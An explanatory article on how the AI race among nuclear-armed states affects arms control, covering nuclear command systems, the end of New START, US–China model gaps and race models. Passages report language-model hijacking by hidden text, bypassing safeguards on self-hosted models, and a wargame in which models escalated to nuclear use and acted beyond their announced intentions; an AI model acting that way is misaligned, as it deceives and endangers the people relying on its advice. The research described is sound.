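# The AI race among nuclear-armed states and its effect on arms control talks

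## AI in nuclear forces and what arms control means

The AI race among nuclear-armed states is a competition to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to economic and military use before rivals do. Here, AI means software that learns from data to perform tasks such as spotting a missile launcher in a satellite photograph, summarising intelligence reports or planning a series of actions. The race affects arms control because governments consider what they believe about a rival's strength when deciding whether to limit weapons, and missiles are much easier to count than software is to assess.

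Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports that all nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the institute's yearbook, puts the global total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of those stockpiled warheads. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that China has around 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other state, and that North Korea has perhaps 60.

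### Second strikes and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation. A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with nuclear weapons. To protect this capability, states put missiles on submarines and trucks, which are hard for an attacker to find.

Suppose a state has 200 warheads and its rival expects to destroy 80 per cent of them in a surprise attack. Forty would survive, and no sane leader would accept forty nuclear explosions in return. If better tracking raises the expected success rate to 98 per cent, only four would survive, and the rival might hope to shoot those down. The threatened state can make the same calculation, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire its weapons before it loses them, even if it never wanted a war.

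Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces quickly, though the usual academic definition covers only the incentive to strike first. AI could damage strategic stability by making hidden forces easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, considers this one of the most destabilising possibilities. He argues that if AI let a state reliably locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines, its rivals would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate.

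Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University, however, argued in 2018 that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information where states distrust each other, and that a state can protect its second strike by hardening its missile silos. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, describes their argument along with the worries of other Chinese experts. Hardening helps protect missiles in silos but not submarines, which depend on staying hidden.

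### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. The American system is the best documented. It consists of an estimated 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). All of them serve a requirement that *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as "always/never": a launch must always be possible when the President orders it, and never possible by accident or without that order.

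An intercontinental ballistic missile fired at the United States would arrive in less than thirty minutes. Satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of lift-off. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom would then pick it up in mid-flight, giving a second reading from a different kind of sensor. Staff at command centres in the Pentagon and at US Strategic Command in Omaha, Nebraska, would follow the reports as they came in.

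If the warning looks serious, the President joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers. Only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons. Advisers can advise the President, but they must then transmit and carry out the order (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The order goes out as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack has destroyed the command centres on the ground, aircraft that serve as flying command posts can send the order instead.

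In some crises, leaders might have days or weeks to decide. Command systems also differ among the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia and the United States each have a large Cold War system under a single decision-maker. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe China's system as much simpler and free of the burden of refitting old hardware. Chinese launch orders would most likely pass from the Central Military Commission straight to the missile units. India and Pakistan each have a command authority under the prime minister, and in Pakistan a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, holds much of the practical responsibility.

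### Where AI could enter

AI could do work at almost every stage before and after the decision. The uses in the table draw on Saltini and colleagues' survey of the American system, and the errors illustrate what might follow from each use.

| Stage | What AI could do | How an error could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data, tell warheads from decoys, reduce false alarms | A false track looks like a confirmed attack |
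| Intelligence analysis | Search images and other data for changes in a rival's forces | Analysts mistake an exercise for preparations for war |
| Planning | Simulate many scenarios, update and rank lists of targets | The plans omit a milder option |
| Decision support | Merge reports into one picture, compare courses of action | Advisers trust a confident but wrong summary |
| Communications | Find a working route for messages when links fail | An order arrives late or not at all |

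Few officials publicly defend letting AI authorise or carry out the use of nuclear weapons, and the United States and China said jointly in 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's main role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) today is support work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair.

Separating the two helps in drafting a rule, but in practice one affects the other. A president can have full authority over the launch and still decide on the basis of a picture that software has put together. Shanahan worries that leaders may not even know software was involved. An AI model used in ordinary intelligence work can influence an assessment that nuclear planners later rely on, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias. Kimball (2026), in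 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop", the requirement that a person take part before a system acts, so two governments could accept the principle and mean quite different things by it.

AI also affects nuclear risk outside NC3. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. AI in conventional forces can also affect nuclear risk because these forces often share satellites, command links or missiles with nuclear forces, an overlap called entanglement. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both. The attacker may intend a conventional operation, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear deterrent. A rule limited to AI in NC3 would not cover such an attack.

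### Arms control and its neighbours

Arms control is agreed restraint between potential enemies on making, deploying or using weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term broadly to cover denying others access to a technology, banning a weapon, capping its numbers or restricting its use in war. States can do this through a treaty, a non-binding text or even a tacit understanding. New START, for example, was a US-Russian treaty that capped the size of long-range nuclear forces.

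A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting or removing weapons. The classic example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could ask each other what was happening.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Under New START, American inspectors could visit Russian nuclear bases at short notice, and Russian inspectors could do the same in the United States. States can also verify compliance without visits, using their own satellites and other intelligence, which treaties call "national technical means". Verification requires enough openness to make cheating visible, but CNAS notes that the transparency that might calm a competitor can also expose weaknesses in a state's own forces.

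In a unilateral declaration, a state announces its own policy without asking for anything in exchange. One example is China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which it restated in a November 2025 white paper. Such a pledge can shape how a state trains and equips its forces, but no other government is a party to it, and China could withdraw its pledge without breaking an agreement.

These categories are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is a declaration, even when two presidents make it together. It becomes closer to arms control once the states agree on what it forbids and hold each other to it. Most governments will then want to know how they could verify compliance.

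### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces (long-range missiles and heavy bombers), expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left those forces without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records.

The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, deployed or not. The launcher limit kept either side from storing spares for a sudden expansion. Each country also had to supply data on its forces twice a year, notify the other of changes and launches, and accept up to 18 on-site inspections a year, a US State Department figure cited in Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Each had to show the other new types of weapon and not interfere with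 the other's monitoring satellites. A joint commission met to sort out disputes.

The data gave a baseline, notifications kept it current, and inspectors checked whether it was accurate. Inspections mattered most for counting warheads, because a missile looks much the same from space whether it carries one or several. The American land-based force, for example, has 400 missiles with one warhead each, and about half could carry three. Fully loading those missiles would raise the total from 400 warheads to about 800 without adding any missiles.

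Much of this machinery had stopped well before the treaty lapsed, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The two governments halted inspections and commission meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits, but in three successive annual reports the State Department could not confirm that it was keeping to the warhead limit. One of those reports judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have slightly exceeded it at times. American officials based that judgement on national technical means, which gave them some information without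 inspections but not enough to be certain.

What ended in February 2026, then, was the binding cap and the legal duty to verify. The flow of information had already dried up.

Nothing has replaced the treaty. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump first said this sounded like a good idea but later turned it down, and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China. No such negotiations had begun in any format as of December 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but contains no limits on weapons. The leaders also set no timetable,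 according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### A hypothesis about AI and arms control

The Federation of American Scientists expects planners who have lost the treaty's data to rely more on worst-case assumptions. AI may produce a similar effect with no treaty to lose in the first place. The hypothesis runs as follows:

1. A government believes that it leads in AI, or that it could soon take the lead.
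2. The belief speeds up competition, because the government wants to keep its advantage and its rivals want to erase it.
3. As competition quickens, each side hides more of what its systems can do.
4. Secrecy weakens talks, since negotiators cannot easily set or check limits on capabilities that they refuse to describe.
5. Weaker talks leave each side with less information that could correct the original belief.

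If all five steps hold, a mistaken belief could keep a race going for years. But any of them might fail. A government that thinks it is ahead might prefer to negotiate early to preserve its advantage. Rivals might learn enough from published research and commercial products that official secrecy hardly matters.

Failed talks also have explanations unrelated to AI. Russia tied its return to New START to the war in Ukraine. China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, and it rejects numerical limits, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Nuclear secrecy has also been growing independently of AI. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing figures for its warheads, and France made a similar decision in March 2026. To support the hypothesis, evidence has to show that beliefs about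 AI hinder talks beyond the effect of these older disputes, for instance that officials refuse a limit because they expect to win the AI race.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded several arms control treaties while each was building weapons to use against the other, so rivalry alone does not necessarily prevent agreement.

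## How far the rival states use the same AI

Rival AI developers read the same papers, want the same chips and can download some of each other's finished models, whereas the Soviet Union and the United States hid their warhead designs from each other. In this sense nuclear-armed states use the same AI technology, though they do not necessarily run the same model in their nuclear forces.

### How the technology spreads

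Today's leading language models, programs that learn to predict and produce text, are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers still publish refinements, which rivals adopt. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention, a way to save memory, and the Indian company Sarvam used it in a model released in March 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares recent designs from American, Chinese, Canadian and Indian developers, in which the same components recur. One is the mixture of experts, which activates only part of a large model for each word and so reduces the computation needed to run it.

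Chips come from a much smaller group of companies. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. US export controls keep the best of these chips from China, whose developers also use processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

Finished models spread most easily when a developer publishes the weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes these open-weight releases from open source, which also requires the training data and code. Its timeline of key releases begins in February 2023 with LLaMA, from the American company Meta. Nine of the ten models it lists between January 2025 and August 2026 are Chinese.

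A government can use a rival's open-weight model without asking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers with Nvidia chips. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

Developers can learn from a model even without its weights. In distillation, they put many questions to a strong model and train a weaker one on the answers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A distilled model may reproduce the stronger model's mistakes as well as its abilities.

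### Military users

The best-documented case of military borrowing involves Meta's Llama model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early version into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering military questions. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. The licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who had already downloaded the model. A few days later Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors, so for a time researchers on both sides could build on the same model.

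DeepSeek's models have since attracted more Chinese military interest. In October 2025 Reuters described a dozen tenders from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also presented an autonomous military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology. This evidence doesn't prove that units in the field use the system, because it shows only what the military wants to buy and what Norinco hopes to sell.

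The US Department of Defense openly buys AI from commercial developers. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it gave its staff access to Google's Gemini through a common platform.

There is less evidence about the other states. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carried an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer board. President Putin had already told his government and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI, to work with China on AI. India has its own open-weight models from Sarvam, and Indian officers have said that the army used AI to combine intelligence during the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Pakistan's air force set up a centre for AI and computing in 2020 but has not disclosed which models it uses. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported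 weapons, so Pakistan could acquire Chinese AI as part of other equipment.

No public evidence shows that two states run the same AI model in their nuclear command systems (NC3). Governments keep these systems secret, so the lack of evidence is weak reassurance, but arguments about identical software on both sides of a nuclear crisis are still speculation.

### How large is the gap?

If rivals share so much, a leader may not stay far ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into one capability index and compares when American and Chinese models reached each level. It similarly compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. CAISI (2026) runs its own tests, some of them secret. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models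 had already achieved.

| What is compared | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average | Since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months | April 2026 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and a US model of similar ability | About 6 months | June 2026 | CAISI |
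| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |

The open-weight gap differs from the national gap, though the two overlap because many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights. Raschka put Ergo, a model from the American company Amazon, 177 days behind the frontier, further back than a Chinese open-weight model.

The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives a picture similar to Raschka's. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces the index's ranking for 1 September, in which closed models take the first four places and open models the next four. The report puts the best open model two points behind in one passage and three in another.

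The hardware gap looks much larger. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, estimated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its global dataset and China about 15 per cent. That dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and both estimates are now at least a year old.

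Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, matters even when two models are equally good. If two rival states have models that search satellite images at the same speed per chip, the state with five times the compute can search five times as many images before a mobile missile launcher moves. That might give it a large military advantage that comparing the individual models would not reveal. Cheaper models could offset some of this advantage. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

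The gap could also grow again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lags range from about two months to eight, depending on the method. According to CAISI, the model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, gives 2.2 months. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

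The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends largely on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on problems from one university mathematics contest, so that test no longer distinguishes them. On PortBench, a secret test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing to combine such results. Each model *i* gets an ability score *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI rescales the scores so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

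Public test questions can also end up in training data, which raises a model's scores without making it better at new work. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months on the private ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, notes that tests also go out of date, so it divides the history of the gap into eras and uses different tests for each.

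Some reports measure the gap in points or percentages instead of time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), said the gap had "effectively closed" because the leading American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March. China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither percentage shows how long a follower would need to catch up.

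Epoch AI measures the lag of open models behind the frontier at four months, which is shorter than the gap in points would suggest. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and open models have trailed by 8 points on average in 2026. At a steady pace, that gap would equal a lag of nearly seven months. One likely reason for the difference is that progress comes in jumps. If the leader releases a model that is 8 points better than its last one, the gap grows by 8 points overnight, but a follower that had just matched the old model is at first only days late in reaching the new level.

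The size of the American lead also depends on the type of task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" that lead, citing its first-place finish in a test of website programming. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported a wide gap in hacking ability. The most capable American models could take full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 hacking tasks, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

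The Decoder suggests that distillation may account for some of that weakness. If an American company's public service refuses hacking requests, a developer cannot collect many good answers to train on. That would make distillation a poor way to acquire the skills a military rival might want most.

CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, which has a reason to prefer a large gap. It chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results, so its figures deserve some weight, but outsiders cannot check the secret tests. The lag in late 2026 seems to be around three or four months on widely used public tests, probably longer on unfamiliar work, and perhaps longer still in cyber operations. None of these tests covers tasks such as tracking submarines, and testers can compare only the models they can access.

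### Do similar systems fail together?

Shared technology could also cause rivals' AI systems to make the same mistakes. Suppose that two states each use AI to judge whether an ambiguous launch is an attack, and that each system wrongly classifies 1 per cent of harmless launches as attacks. The damage depends on whether the two systems misjudge the same launches. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 harmless launches that both states observe.

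| When one system errs, the other errs | Events on which both err | Events on which at least one errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent errors) | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| 30% of the time | 3 | 17 |
| Every time (identical errors) | 10 | 10 |

If each side's system gives a false alarm once in 100 launches, both will do so on the same launch once in 10,000 if their errors are independent, and once in 100 if their errors are identical. Correlated errors reduce the number of launches that produce any false alarm, but they remove a safeguard, since a side that reads an event correctly may stay calm and explain what happened. If both sides misread it, each may take the other's alarm as proof that something is wrong.

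In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

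On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. The researchers also found strong correlation in a third experiment, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

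Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, American and Chinese models could make increasingly similar errors as both improve, even if neither side copies the other.

Random guessing is a rather weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. An error in the official answer key would also make two good models look wrong in the same way, which could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models. The 60 per cent figure cannot go into the table above because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, while the table uses the chance that one model errs when the other does.

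The results apply more directly to checks inside a single government. When Kim and colleagues had some models grade others, the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. An intelligence agency that buys a second model to check the first may get less protection against errors than it expects.

The evidence on whether rival states use the same AI for nuclear warning is indirect. Their warning systems use different sensors, and each state mostly watches the other's territory, so the systems seldom process exactly the same data. A shared weakness is more plausible in office work such as summarising reports, where both sides may use general language models.

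### Three models in a simulated nuclear crisis

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. The more escalatory side usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that escalated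 the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games (20 of 21) "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side struck a military target with a nuclear weapon. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. A player reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen.

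The models behaved quite differently, especially when a game had a deadline. The wins below leave out games against copies.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once it reached nuclear actions. It threatened strategic strikes in 64 per cent of its games but never launched an all-out attack. GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had time, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game when a deadline was approaching. Gemini was the hardest to predict and did what it had announced only half the time.

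No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return its forces to their starting positions.

The rules may have encouraged this. Escalation usually won territory, the score did not count civilian deaths, and threats of strategic attack had their full effect only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The deadline games also had different storylines from the others, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and storyline.

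A simulation like this can show that a model's restraint depends on how someone frames the problem, which is useful to know before an officer asks one for advice. It cannot show how often states would use nuclear weapons, because real leaders have advisers, answer to the public, and know that they and their families could die. Payne's sample was also small, and the developers have since released newer models. All three models were American, so the games cannot show whether an American and a Chinese model would escalate in the same way. But the three differed in when they used nuclear weapons, so two states with similar technology might get very different advice.

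### Short leads and shared accidents

A lead of three to eight months is short by military standards, since armed forces often take years to bring a new system into service. A rival may have an equally good model before the leader has put its own to use. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). The lead is also easy to doubt, because officials who prefer a different estimate can find a test that supports it.

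But similarity also gives rivals a practical subject for talks. Language models in any country may follow text hidden in a document as if it were an instruction from their user, which is known as hijacking. If hijacking corrupted a Chinese intelligence summary during a crisis, the United States would be in danger too. This shared weakness does not guarantee cooperation, because a government that discovers such a flaw might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Still, the two sides could discuss hijacking without describing their military systems, since CAISI has already tested the same 31 published attacks on both American and Chinese models.

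## How a perceived technological lead drives rivalry and delays agreement

A lead of a few months in AI becomes dangerous when two governments each have to guess how large it is and what the other will do with it, though the lead alone need not make them enemies. Political scientists recognized this kind of uncertainty in competition over battleships and missiles long before AI.

### The security dilemma

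A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed enough ships to protect its trade, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain believed it was meant for use against Britain.

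Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell which a state is preparing for. If defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, and the race tends to stabilise. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, while an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it buys.

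| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defence look alike | Peaceful states arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first | States alarm each other, but most can still be secure at once |
| Attack and defence look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Very stable |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the top left-hand cell, partly because leaders wrongly expected attack to bring a quick victory. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. He writes that decision makers "act in terms of the vulnerability they feel", which may differ from their actual danger.

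Much military AI belongs in the top row of the table. Software that searches sonar data for traces of submarines can show a navy how well its own are hidden, and it can also find a rival's. Jervis described the same difficulty with the anti-submarine technology of the 1970s, which the United States wanted to protect its shipping but could also use to threaten Soviet missile submarines. A program that finds security flaws can be used on a state's own network or on a rival's. From the outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to train a weather model or a targeting system.

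Analysts disagree about whether AI favours attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report warnings that AI could expose a rival's hidden nuclear forces or enable an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems. Rendall and colleagues add that because AI is hard to count, two rival governments may each conclude that they would win a war.

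### How the size of a lead affects risk

The security dilemma explains why rivals compete, but a government must also decide how many precautions to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

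A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can still win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it a chance of success of almost *s* − *D*. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, an outcome worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if

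*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader sets its level of caution, *s*, at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. Being more cautious would tempt the follower to overtake it, while being less cautious would add risk for no benefit.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
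| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to overtake, for an expected value of 0.2. Staying behind gives it a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety from 0.4 to 0.6, the follower would overtake, because doing so would be worth almost 0.4 and staying behind would be worth 0.3.

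Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone knows the true size of the lead, but their model can also be used to calculate how much a mistake would add to the risk. If enmity stays at 0.5 and the true lead is 0.4, but the leader believes it is only 0.2, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.4. It will then run a 60 per cent risk of disaster, although it could have won with a risk of 20 per cent.

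Now suppose the leader makes the opposite mistake and believes its lead is 0.4 when it is really 0.2. It chooses a safety level of 0.8. A follower that knows the true lead overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader loses the race, but the risk of disaster is about 40 per cent, lower than the 60 per cent that a correct estimate would have produced. In this model, underrating one's own lead is more dangerous for everyone than overrating it, though a government that fears losing will worry more about overrating it.

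Armstrong and colleagues also found that more knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two teams with maximum enmity and random capabilities between 0 and 2 have no chance of causing a disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both, because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut its precautions. When enmity and the range of capabilities are both low, knowing both capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own, though knowing neither is still safest. The researchers add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

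### Where the model may mislead

The disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* is an AI accident, so the model fits nuclear rivals best where a government could field a system sooner by testing it less and where a failure would endanger both sides, as with software that might falsely report an attack. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A state that expected its rival to suffer most would presumably take more risks.

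The model also assumes that a rival's victory is no worse than a disaster, so it leaves out leaders who would rather lose the race than risk a catastrophe to win it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets the cost of losing control of AI exceed the value of winning. In its model, a leading state and a trailing one each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

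If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe, both race, especially when they are almost level. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep to it, or the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. A joint pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage. The researchers chose the 15 per cent figure themselves, based on surveys of experts, which they admit are very uncertain.

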